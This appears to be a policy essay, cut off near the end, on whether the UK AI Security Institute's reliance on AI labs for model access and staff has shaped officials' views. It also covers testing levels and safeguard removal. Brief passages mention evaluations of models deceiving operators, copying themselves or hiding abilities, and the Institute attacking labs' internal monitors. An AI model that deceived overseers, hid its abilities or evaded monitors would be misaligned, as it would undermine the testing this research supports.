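# UK government dependence on AI companies for model access and expertise at the AI summits

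## The Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and the summits they served

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It began in 2023 as a taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name in 2025. Its staff have also supplied evidence to a series of international AI summits, which the UK started at Bletchley Park in 2023. The models belong to private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ("the labs"), and no British law obliges the labs to let the Institute test them. The Institute has also hired some of its leading staff from the labs. Critics think officials in this position will end up seeing AI and its dangers much as the labs do.

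### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in March 2023, was a frontier model then but would not be one now. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government policy paper that founded the Institute, acknowledges that the term is "contested". It uses a loose working definition, the cutting edge of the technology, and extends the Institute's scope to narrow systems, built for a single task, that could do great harm.

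A trained model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by training it further. Some companies publish their weights, while others keep them private and sell use of the model through a website or programming interface, which lets them watch, limit or cut off that use at any time. Outside testers who don't have the weights therefore depend on access that the company controls.

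Safeguards are the measures a company adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The company may train the model to refuse them, filter questions and answers, or close the accounts of people who keep making them. Most of this protection depends on the company keeping control of the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's filters, and can often train it to stop refusing.

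An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. To test whether a model could help a novice with a biological weapon, for example, evaluators can ask it questions that require expert laboratory knowledge and have specialists mark the answers. To test its hacking ability, they can have it attack a practice network and record how far it gets. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the evaluators failed to draw it out. In the founding paper, ministers listed this second possibility as a problem for the Institute to research.

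Pre-deployment access lets an outside body run such tests before the public gets the model. A warning after release comes late, since millions of people may already be using the model. If the company has published the weights, the warning comes too late, because nobody can recall them.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. A foundation model is an AI system, trained on a massive amount of data, that companies can adapt to many products. In the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers spoke of "accelerating the UK's capability" in the technology. At this point they wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt foundation models as well as make them safe.

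The emphasis shifted over the summer. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, as chair. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth placed the work "in the lead up to the first global summit on AI Safety". That month Sunak also announced that the leading labs had promised the government priority access to their models. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September.

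In a progress report published the same day, the team called itself a "startup inside government" and said it wanted to give public researchers the resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. It had seven new advisers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It said its researchers, some of them from the labs, had more than 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, about ten times the figure 11 weeks earlier. The team argued that it was needed because a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework".

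The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), its purpose was to find good ways of handling the dangers of frontier AI, including harm to society, deliberate misuse and systems that escape human control. The government had encouraged the companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. In *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa counts 29 states, including China, that supported the Bletchley Declaration. These states undertook to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. A year later, Ilott and Leung, two of the Institute's leaders, recalled in *Our First Year* the summit's conclusion that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

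On the second day, Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, alongside a statement on testing that governments and developers had agreed. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the Taskforce's researchers became the first staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept responsibility for finding new public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's AI industry, which left the institute to focus on safety.

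In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers again used the homework phrase, promising to make sure that developers were not marking their own homework. The same press release included warm endorsements from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and from executives at Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Inflection. Sam Altman of OpenAI called such work "integral to our mission". The institute was not an inspectorate, which would not usually launch with testimonials from the firms it was going to inspect.

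### What the founding paper allowed

The UK government gave the Institute three functions. It was to evaluate advanced AI systems, to carry out and encourage basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The last of these was to happen "on a voluntary basis". Early evaluations would cover four areas:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with honest uses that could also serve an attacker. Ministers named cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation campaigns and the acquisition of weapons.
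- Societal impacts, such as psychological harm, loss of privacy, bias, discrimination and damage to democracy. Some of this work would have to wait until after release, when evaluators could draw on usage data and reports of incidents.
- System safety and security. Here evaluators would attack a complete system as a real adversary might, or take a single safeguard and examine it closely. The government stated flatly that existing safeguards could not stop a determined person.
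- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself, adapt to human attempts to intervene, or help to build more powerful AI.

Ministers wrote that the Institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine regulation. Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests, and it would not designate any system as safe or bear any responsibility for decisions to release one.

The Institute had a decent scientific reason for refusing to certify models. Tests may miss what a model can do, so a clean result shows only that the evaluators found no danger, not that there is none. Certification would have claimed more than the tests could support. That reason does not explain the refusal to take part in release decisions, since a government can use imperfect tests to delay a product, as it does with medicines. Ministers chose to leave the decision with the companies. If the Institute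 found something alarming, it could tell the lab and the government, but no legal consequence followed. The founding paper mentions only "processes", still under development, for companies to act where governments identified a risk.

The case for a public tester nevertheless rested on distrust of the companies, or at least on an unwillingness to take their word. The government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems were happening inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders were "unable to verify the results". There was no common standard of quality. Some tests also needed secret knowledge, for instance about weapons, that only a state could supply, which suggests that the Institute's relationship with the companies was not purely one of dependence.

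The AI Safety Institute's founding paper sets out both the case for independence from the labs and the plan for relying on them. Ministers wrote that the Institute's research and evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems", and that they would "seek" from the companies the access already promised to the Taskforce. They were also arranging for companies to share expertise, possibly by lending staff.

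### The later summits and the new name

The Bletchley summit gave the Institute a continuing role in the summit process. Countries attending agreed to a report on the state of the science, covering the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group, and the Institute housed the secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations.

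The UK and South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024 to get firmer safety commitments from the companies. Sixteen of them promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* records that the Institute published the first version of the science report and its own first test results before the summit. In April, it had tested publicly available models for cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour. The tests listed did not include societal impacts, one of the four areas in the founding paper. By then, the technical team had more than 30 researchers.

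France used the Paris summit of February 2025 to widen the discussion to jobs, investment and AI in the public interest. By then, about 100 experts, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, had completed the full science report. Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

Within days Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary in a Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

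Rachovitsa sees the refusal in Paris and the new name as a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities, but overstates the change in the Institute's work by arguing that it now deals only with security risks. The AI Security Institute still lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control them if they do not, and whether they could copy themselves or evade oversight, none of which is security in the narrow sense of keeping out malicious people. Rachovitsa is more accurate about societal impacts. The Institute removed that phrase from its public materials, along with references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare, and what remains appears under the headings "societal resilience" and "human influence". Bias and discrimination, which the founding paper covered, are hard to find there.

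India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its purpose was to spread the benefits of AI, particularly to developing countries.

### Money, staff and legal position in late 2026

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, and a minister told peers that the AI Security Institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. In late November the Institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. The website lists funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. DSIT's last annual report said the Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers.

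The Spending Review of June 2025 set aside £240 million for the Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October 2026. This is generous for government research but tiny by the industry's standards. In the Lords debate on DSIT, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put the leading companies' spending on AI at about £500 billion for the year, some 7,500 times the Institute's annual budget.

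The October package also included up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for the use of AI models. The credits support a new AI Biosecurity Lab, not the Institute, so they do not fund testing of either company. But they make both companies contributors to British government science while another part of the government examines their products.

The legal position has not changed since 2023. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The MPs called the Institute's work invaluable, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about whether something is safe.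 *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that only legislation would change this.

The Institute's access to models also depends on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that it returned because the US government reversed its position. Britain had no legal power to demand the models while access was suspended.

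Ministers founded the Institute so that AI companies would not be left to assess their own models, but it could assess those models only if the companies cooperated. The question is whether this dependence changed what British officials believed about AI, and what they then did about it.

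## What cognitive capture means and what would show it

Regulatory capture is the steering of public policy towards the interests of the industry it concerns and away from the public interest. The crude methods are money and the promise of a job. In cognitive capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions and its account of the problem without being bribed or threatened, and then do in good faith roughly what the industry would have asked for. This is very hard to prove, because from the outside a captured official looks just like one who weighed the evidence and happens to agree with the industry.

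### Where the idea came from

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) traces much of the research on capture to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry generally obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler explained this by self-interest. A licensing rule that keeps out new competitors may earn a few established firms a lot of money while costing each of their customers only a little, so the firms organise to get the rule and the customers don't organise to stop it.

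Stigler also proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss reject this method because every regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners is, in the words they quote from the economist Roger Noll, "virtually certain to succeed". The labs' endorsements of the Institute in 2023 could be misread in the same way. Companies might welcome a testing body because they expect it to go easy on them or because they expect it to do useful work, and the endorsements fit either explanation.

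People began to describe capture as "cognitive" during the financial crisis. In August 2008 the economist Willem Buiter told a gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the US Federal Reserve had absorbed Wall Street's outlook. *Central banks and financial crises* (Buiter, 2008) described officials who internalise, "as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the interest they oversee. The blog post *Buiter on the central banks* reproduces the passage with Buiter's two main examples: the Fed's response to the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, and its emergency interest rate cut in January 2008.

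Another explanation for both examples is that the Fed feared a recession and acted to prevent one. The economist Alan Blinder, the invited respondent, defended the Fed in a speech that Macroblog's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008) calls witty and as forthright as Buiter's. In his published version, Buiter thanks Blinder for showing "that you can be both extremely funny and quite wrong on the substance". Neither could know for certain what the Fed's officials were thinking, and arguments about cognitive capture have typically had the same problem ever since.

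The law professor James Kwak tried to say how the osmosis works. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, names three channels:

- Identity. Regulators more readily accept the views of people they regard as members of their own group. In laboratory experiments, people give more money to members of their group even when the experimenter has sorted everyone at random.
- Status. Regulators more readily accept the views of people they look up to. In one experiment, players in a bargaining game offered more money to "stars" who had supposedly done well in a trivia quiz, though the experimenters had in effect picked the stars at random.
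- Relationships. Regulators more readily accept the views of people in their social networks.

Kwak also describes a 2010 visit by staff of the new US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for another agency that regulated the bank.

All three channels could plausibly operate between the Institute and the labs. The field is small, the labs employ many of its most admired researchers, and some of the Institute's staff used to work there. Kwak also draws on the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley for a further mechanism, information asymmetry, which fits the Institute at least as well. An agency acting in good faith may depend on companies for information and lack the means to examine it sceptically.

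Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, acknowledges that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology", meaning officials acting on their own view of the world. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, so the effect of cultural capture is hard to isolate. Kwak defends the theory by arguing that a government that guards only against bribery leaves every other kind of influence unchecked. That is a good reason to build safeguards, though a much weaker one for concluding that a particular body has been captured.

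### A stricter standard

Carpenter and Moss think that critics diagnose capture far too freely. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulator of the railways. Olney predicted that the commission would become more and more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things" as it aged, which describes cognitive capture more than a century before the term existed. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected this to happen.

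Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things. The critic must first define the public interest specifically enough that others could show the definition is mistaken. The critic must then give evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the critic must show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss call this the gold standard and accept that it will miss some real cases. They have doubts even about their best American candidate, the board that used to control which airlines could fly which routes.

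The requirement of intent is hard to apply to cognitive capture, because officials can absorb an industry's outlook without anyone planning it. Kwak accepts that cultural capture is not necessarily capture in this strict sense, though it becomes one route to it when an industry sets out to cultivate its regulators. Critics of the Institute can allege that the labs offered access and staff to shape official thinking, which would require evidence of the labs' intentions. They can instead allege that officials absorbed the labs' outlook without any such plan. The second charge is easier to believe, and if policy went wrong as a result, the harm to the public would be the same. But it is mainly a criticism of the government's arrangements, and much less of the companies.

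### What researchers have found in AI policy

Warnings about capture are common in AI policy, including one from a House of Lords committee in 2024, but they rest on little research. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most were American congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. One worked at a British think tank, and none worked for a company building general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

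Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It covers steering officials towards some problems and away from others, and supplying the measures by which they judge success. Information management, in which a company withholds what it knows or shares only the flattering part, came up in nine. These counts reflect the concerns of well-informed outsiders who were prompted with a list, and don't measure how often companies did these things or whether any official acted differently as a result.

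The same interviews also contain evidence against cognitive capture. Most interviewees did not think that the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as Kwak says bank regulators identified with banks, though experts in seven interviews worried about the status of company executives and engineers. Wei and colleagues warn that their sample was not random and that the results may not hold outside the United States. The interviews are also dated, since they took place when the Institute was about three months old.

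In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and searched 100 news articles for them. The mechanisms ranged from lobbying and the revolving door (the movement of staff between public bodies and the industry they oversee) to hyping technology and ignoring the law. Twenty-five articles came from a collection that the researchers and their colleagues had built up while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits and the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none.

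Each instance in that figure means that two readers agreed an article reported something on the list. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a public summary by Birhane's own group, reports "249 cases fitting capture patterns", which is easy to misread as a count of confirmed capture. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture or its causes. Several items on the list would not pass Carpenter and Moss's tests. One of the most common is disregard for existing laws, but a company can break copyright law without changing any official's mind. The labels were also hard to apply. Before discussing their differences, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

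The study's findings about ideas are more useful. One of the 27 mechanisms, "Government adopting industry framing", is close to cognitive capture and appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness. The most common arguments overall were that regulation stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape. None of the 11 recurring arguments concerned catastrophic risk. The readers were looking for arguments that companies and governments use to justify weak oversight, so they might not have counted a safety argument even where a company had introduced it. Still, the industry ideas that governments repeated in these articles were mostly about growth, while critics of the Bletchley summit tend to complain that the labs taught officials to fear distant catastrophes.

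*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) offers a way to connect the two complaints, arguing that companies use safety work itself to fend off binding law. In 2024, for instance, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to a proposed Californian law by calling the immaturity of evaluation science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies promise instead to add protections if a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. On this account, outside evaluators and government institutes, including the British one, lend such promises scientific authority.

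Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. Their evidence is mostly what companies have published and submitted to governments, which shows what the companies argued but is weak evidence of what persuaded anyone. Amodei's point might also be correct. If nobody yet knows how to measure a danger reliably, a detailed law about measuring it could well be bad.

Other writers draw opposite conclusions from the risk of capture. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues for passing fewer new laws because large technology companies would end up shaping them. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want an openly anti-capitalist policy with democratic control over the infrastructure. Both papers mainly argue about what governments should do, and neither helps much to determine whether a given institution is captured.

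### The argument in four steps

The case that dependence on the labs led to the capture of British officials makes four claims:

1. Dependence: the Institute needs access, information or expertise that it can get only from the labs.
2. Control of terms: the labs use that need to decide what the Institute may test, when it may test it, and what it may publish.
3. Adoption of the industry's view: because of this relationship, officials come to see AI and its dangers as the labs do.
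4. Effect on policy: the government then acts differently from how it would otherwise have acted, to the benefit of the labs and at the expense of the public.

It is possible to accept the first claim and reject the other three. Each needs its own evidence.

The best evidence of dependence would be a company's refusal that the Institute could do nothing about, or a test that it could not run without a company's help. Evidence that the Institute has alternatives would count against dependence. It can test released models as any customer can, and download models whose developers publish the weights. The government may also be able to bargain with its secret knowledge about weapons.

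Even complete dependence would not prove capture. *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a study of financial regulation by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes "necessary dependencies" between regulators and firms, because the firms know more. It says it is difficult to judge objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. An industry body has an interest in the milder reading, but the point holds. Nearly every regulator gets most of its information from the firms it regulates, so if dependence were enough, nearly every regulator would count as captured and the charge would be meaningless. Most regulators can demand the information by law, but the AI Security Institute cannot. This raises the risk of capture but doesn't show that it has happened.

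Evidence that companies control the terms of access would include an agreement that let a company veto publication, testing periods too short for serious work, or a loss of access after an unflattering report. It would count against the claim if the Institute chose its own tests, published results that embarrassed a lab, and still got access to the next model. Restrictions alone are ambiguous, because a company has legitimate reasons to protect its weights and to keep working instructions for misuse from being published.

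Officials who know that access is voluntary may soften a report without anyone asking them to, and this would leave no trace in the correspondence. The lack of a documented threat is therefore only weak evidence that the labs have no influence over the Institute. Comparisons would be more informative, for example between the Institute's reports on models it got by agreement and its reports on models it could have tested anyway, or between its findings and those of testers with no obligations to the company.

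Capture becomes cognitive when officials adopt the industry's view, and this step is the hardest to establish. Officials and labs can agree for other reasons. If a lab reports that its model can break into a computer network, and the Institute finds the same in its own test, they agree because they have examined the same model. Both may also have taken an idea from someone else, such as academic researchers who were worried about AI before either of them.

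The claim of cognitive capture would be stronger if officials changed their minds after dealing with the labs, if those with the most contact changed the most, or if they accepted claims from a lab that they would have questioned from anyone else. Researchers could also survey staff on how closely they identify with the industry, as some have done with financial supervisors. The claim would be weaker if officials had held the view before they met the labs, or if scientists with no ties to industry had reached it independently. The most informative cases are those in which the labs' commercial interest conflicts with the evidence, because an official who sides with the evidence in such a case is hard to describe as captured.

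People who shape policy may also have held industry-friendly views from the start. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees observed that companies can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them. A government could produce the same result by hiring such people. This would be selection rather than osmosis, because nobody's beliefs would have changed, but the effect on policy could be identical.

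Critics must also say which industry view they think officials have adopted. A company that publishes its weights and a company that sells access to a private model want different rules, and some investors want hardly any rules. If every position officials could take counts as some company's position, no evidence could disprove the claim of capture.

**Effect on policy.** The critic needs to identify a decision that would have gone differently without the capture. The strongest evidence would be a bill that ministers dropped, or a subject they removed from an agenda, because of advice that the labs had shaped. The claim would be weaker if another cause could fully explain the decision, such as pressure from Washington, a shortage of parliamentary time, or the government's own wish for investment. Companies can also lobby ministers directly, without the Institute's help. Wei and colleagues'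 interviewees described industry attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, which is a binding law and not a voluntary testing arrangement. The critic also has to say what the public interest required, and the same interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation.

### Can a body with no powers be captured?

Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens to regulation, "in law or application". The Institute is not a regulator, so on a strict reading the definition does not apply to it.

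This is too lenient on the Institute. Kwak says the ideas in his chapter could apply to parts of government other than regulatory agencies, and Wei and colleagues include indirect capture, in which an industry influences academics, auditors or journalists who then influence policymakers. An advisory body inside government could be an intermediary of this kind. But Wei and colleagues require that the intermediary in turn affect policy, so harm from capture of the Institute would have to appear in what ministers decided, what Parliament did or did not pass, or what other governments took from the summits. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak regulation or none, and few were worried about the kind Stigler described, which protects big firms from new competitors.

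Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish or replace the regulation. By analogy, an Institute that was sometimes too lenient with the labs could still be worth having if otherwise only the labs would test their models. Yew and Judge's argument suggests that even an Institute that tested honestly and reported everything it found could leave the public less protected than it would otherwise have been, if ministers or MPs put off legislation because a respected public body seemed to be dealing with the problem.

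## How voluntary access to models worked

The Institute's access to unreleased models goes back to one sentence in *PM London Tech Week speech* (Sunak, 2023). On 12 June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

A lab could keep the promise of "early or priority access" by offering either one. Early access would let officials examine a model before its public release. Priority access could mean much less, such as a generous allowance on a product already on sale. Sunak didn't name a model, set a date or say what officials would be able to do with the models. Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, reported asking all three labs how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating.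 A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) warned that, with no legal framework in place, the companies could influence how Britain approached the safety of their own products.

In its first progress report, published on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote that, as Sunak had announced, the companies "have already committed to giving us deep model access", although Sunak had not said "deep". The Taskforce was also arranging computing power for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, and for interpretability research. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to work out how it produces its answers, and they can do very little of this through a chat window.

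Three weeks later, officials were still asking for that kind of access. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), a summary of a Financial Times story that cited anonymous sources, described negotiations over examining the models' internal operations. The developers were reluctant because they feared giving away trade secrets and attracting cyberattacks. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* said a deal would be the first time AI companies had opened their inner workings to a government.

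In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given on 26 October, Sunak said the companies "have already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Thirteen days later Matt Clifford, who had represented him in preparing the summit, told MPs that the access agreements with the three labs "are being negotiated". Both statements could be true, since a lab can give testers some access before an agreement is final. But on this evidence, "deep" access was still something the Taskforce hoped to get.

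### The Bletchley testing statement

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement, the host's account of what governments and companies concluded about testing on the second day of the summit. Most of its verbs are noncommittal. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, "noted" that good evaluation is technically hard, and "acknowledged" that it was critical to assess the risks of new models rigorously, both before and after deployment.

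The statement comes closest to an obligation where it says that tests of potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". It does not specify who should conduct the tests or what a company must provide to make them possible. The word "access" does not appear in the statement. No company committed to giving a particular model to a particular government by a particular date. Only Britain made a commitment with a timetable, which was that the Institute would build its evaluation process in time for the models expected in 2024.

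The statement also divided the work by country, which was awkward for Britain. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring external evaluation of frontier models "developed within their countries". OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so, read literally, the statement made the US government responsible for ensuring that their models were tested. Britain could expect to receive the results where governments could share them "safely, securely and appropriately". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. The statement preserved every government's right to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory, but it included no right to test those models. The White House gave much the same priority to the developer's home government when it interrupted the Institute's access in September 2026.

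Ministers described the outcome in much stronger language. Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* called it a "historic agreement". A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers reported "commitments" from the companies to let the Institute test their frontier models before deployment.

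The testing statement contains no such commitments. The companies may have made them in the closed session, and Clifford's evidence implies that they did. But Clifford also told MPs that the statement itself contained an agreement "to provide access", when its actual words are "collaborate on testing". It would therefore have been hard to show later that a company had broken a specific commitment. UKTN (2023) reported on the day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Labour, then in opposition, was promising to require companies to submit new models for independent tests before release, but it has not introduced that requirement since taking office.

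Accounts of the summit differ on how many companies took part. The testing statement lists ten names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Google owns Google DeepMind, so counting them together gives nine companies. Clifford gave MPs this figure, counting seven firms that had already signed voluntary commitments at the White House, the French company Mistral, and Elon Musk's company, which he called X. But in a social media post on the day of the announcement, Clifford gave the number as eight. Infosecurity Magazine reproduced the post below a list that omits xAI and contains eight companies if Google is counted once. The reason for the omission is unclear.

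None of these figures is the number of companies already giving Britain access. That was three at most, the labs in Sunak's June speech.

### What Clifford told MPs

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), taken on 8 November, contains the most useful account of the terms. Clifford, a technology investor who was two days from the end of his government job, spoke fairly freely. He told the committee that the Bletchley agreement was "not a law" and that "in theory" the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", but he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

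The separate access agreements with the three labs were taking time because they raised commercial, security and intellectual property problems. Officials had not asked for the model weights. Clifford's reasoning was that governments should test a model in whatever form the public will get it. Officials should test the chatbot if the company will offer a chatbot, test the model with fine-tuning if customers will be able to fine-tune it, and get the full model if the company will publish the weights. He thought that in many cases the companies themselves would say this did not go far enough.

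The principle is sensible when the danger is an ordinary customer misusing a product, but it works badly for several other dangers. A thief who steals the weights gets a different product from the one on sale. A company may use a model internally for months before any customer sees it. Safeguards also fail, as ministers had admitted in the Institute's founding paper. Officials who accept the public version must therefore spend testing time breaking its safeguards before they can find out what a determined person would find.

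Clifford described one privilege that the public does not get, "logging-free access", under which the companies would not use the government's questions in any future version of a model. Questions about weapons can contain secrets, and this arrangement helps keep them off a company's servers. It also keeps the test useful, because a model trained on the questions may learn to answer them safely while remaining dangerous when someone words them differently.

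Clifford also gave the committee a reason to worry about the time available for testing. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before release, which he called responsible, but it could do so because it had no serious rival then. With competitors close behind, each month of testing would delay sales by a month. The government's secret knowledge gave officials some bargaining power, and *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) gave another reason for the labs to want the Institute's help, which was that national security tests might get a private company into legal trouble.

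### What testers can check at each level of access

"Access" can mean anything from a customer account to a copy of the whole model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, published five days before the summit, examined what access outside researchers need, with the aim of giving them the minimum that is sufficient. For the Institute, the main possibilities are these:

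- The public interface. Testers can see what a customer would see, including whether the model refuses harmful requests. When it refuses, they can't tell whether it would have been able to help. The company can read their questions, limit how many they ask and change the system from one day to the next.
- An unlogged interface. Testers can now use sensitive questions without handing them to the company. They learn nothing further about the model, and unless they can inspect the company's systems they must trust that it really isn't keeping records.
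- A model without safeguards. The company supplies a version that it has not trained to refuse, with the filters switched off. Testers can then measure the underlying ability directly, and by comparing this version with the public one they can estimate how much the safeguards achieve. They still can't tell what further training would bring out.
- Fine-tuning. Testers can train the model on specialist material, such as biology papers, and see whether it becomes more dangerous. This also helps to expose a model that is hiding an ability. If the company runs the training on its own machines, it can restrict the data and the number of attempts.
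- Weights. Testers can run the model as often as their own computers allow, study its internal calculations, and check whether the model they tested is the one that the company later released, provided they can examine that one too. They can't learn much from the weights about the filters and account checks around the finished product. A government that holds the weights must also protect them from thieves.
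- Internal documents. Training records, incident reports and the company's own test results let officials check claims that no experiment on the finished model could settle, for instance whether staff raised an alarm during training. But documents can be incomplete, and officials can't easily tell what is missing.

A tester who had the model's weights but none of the company's documents could miss a problem the company already knew about. If the tester had all the documents but only a customer account, they would have to rely on the company's own experiments, and the company would in effect still be assessing its own model.

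In practice the Institute got more access than Clifford's principle required. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the British and American institutes access to the company's systems "at various stages of model development". In July 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote about attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use, which the public cannot buy. The labs granted this access voluntarily. It suggests that they sometimes let officials see more than a customer would, but it doesn't settle who decided how much officials saw.

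### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model can carry out some dangerous task in 2% of its attempts. If each attempt is independent, the probability that testers see at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, testers who make 10 attempts have an 18% chance of seeing at least one success. They would most likely see ten failures and might honestly report that the model had never managed the task. The chance of seeing a success rises to 64% with 50 attempts and 98% with 200.

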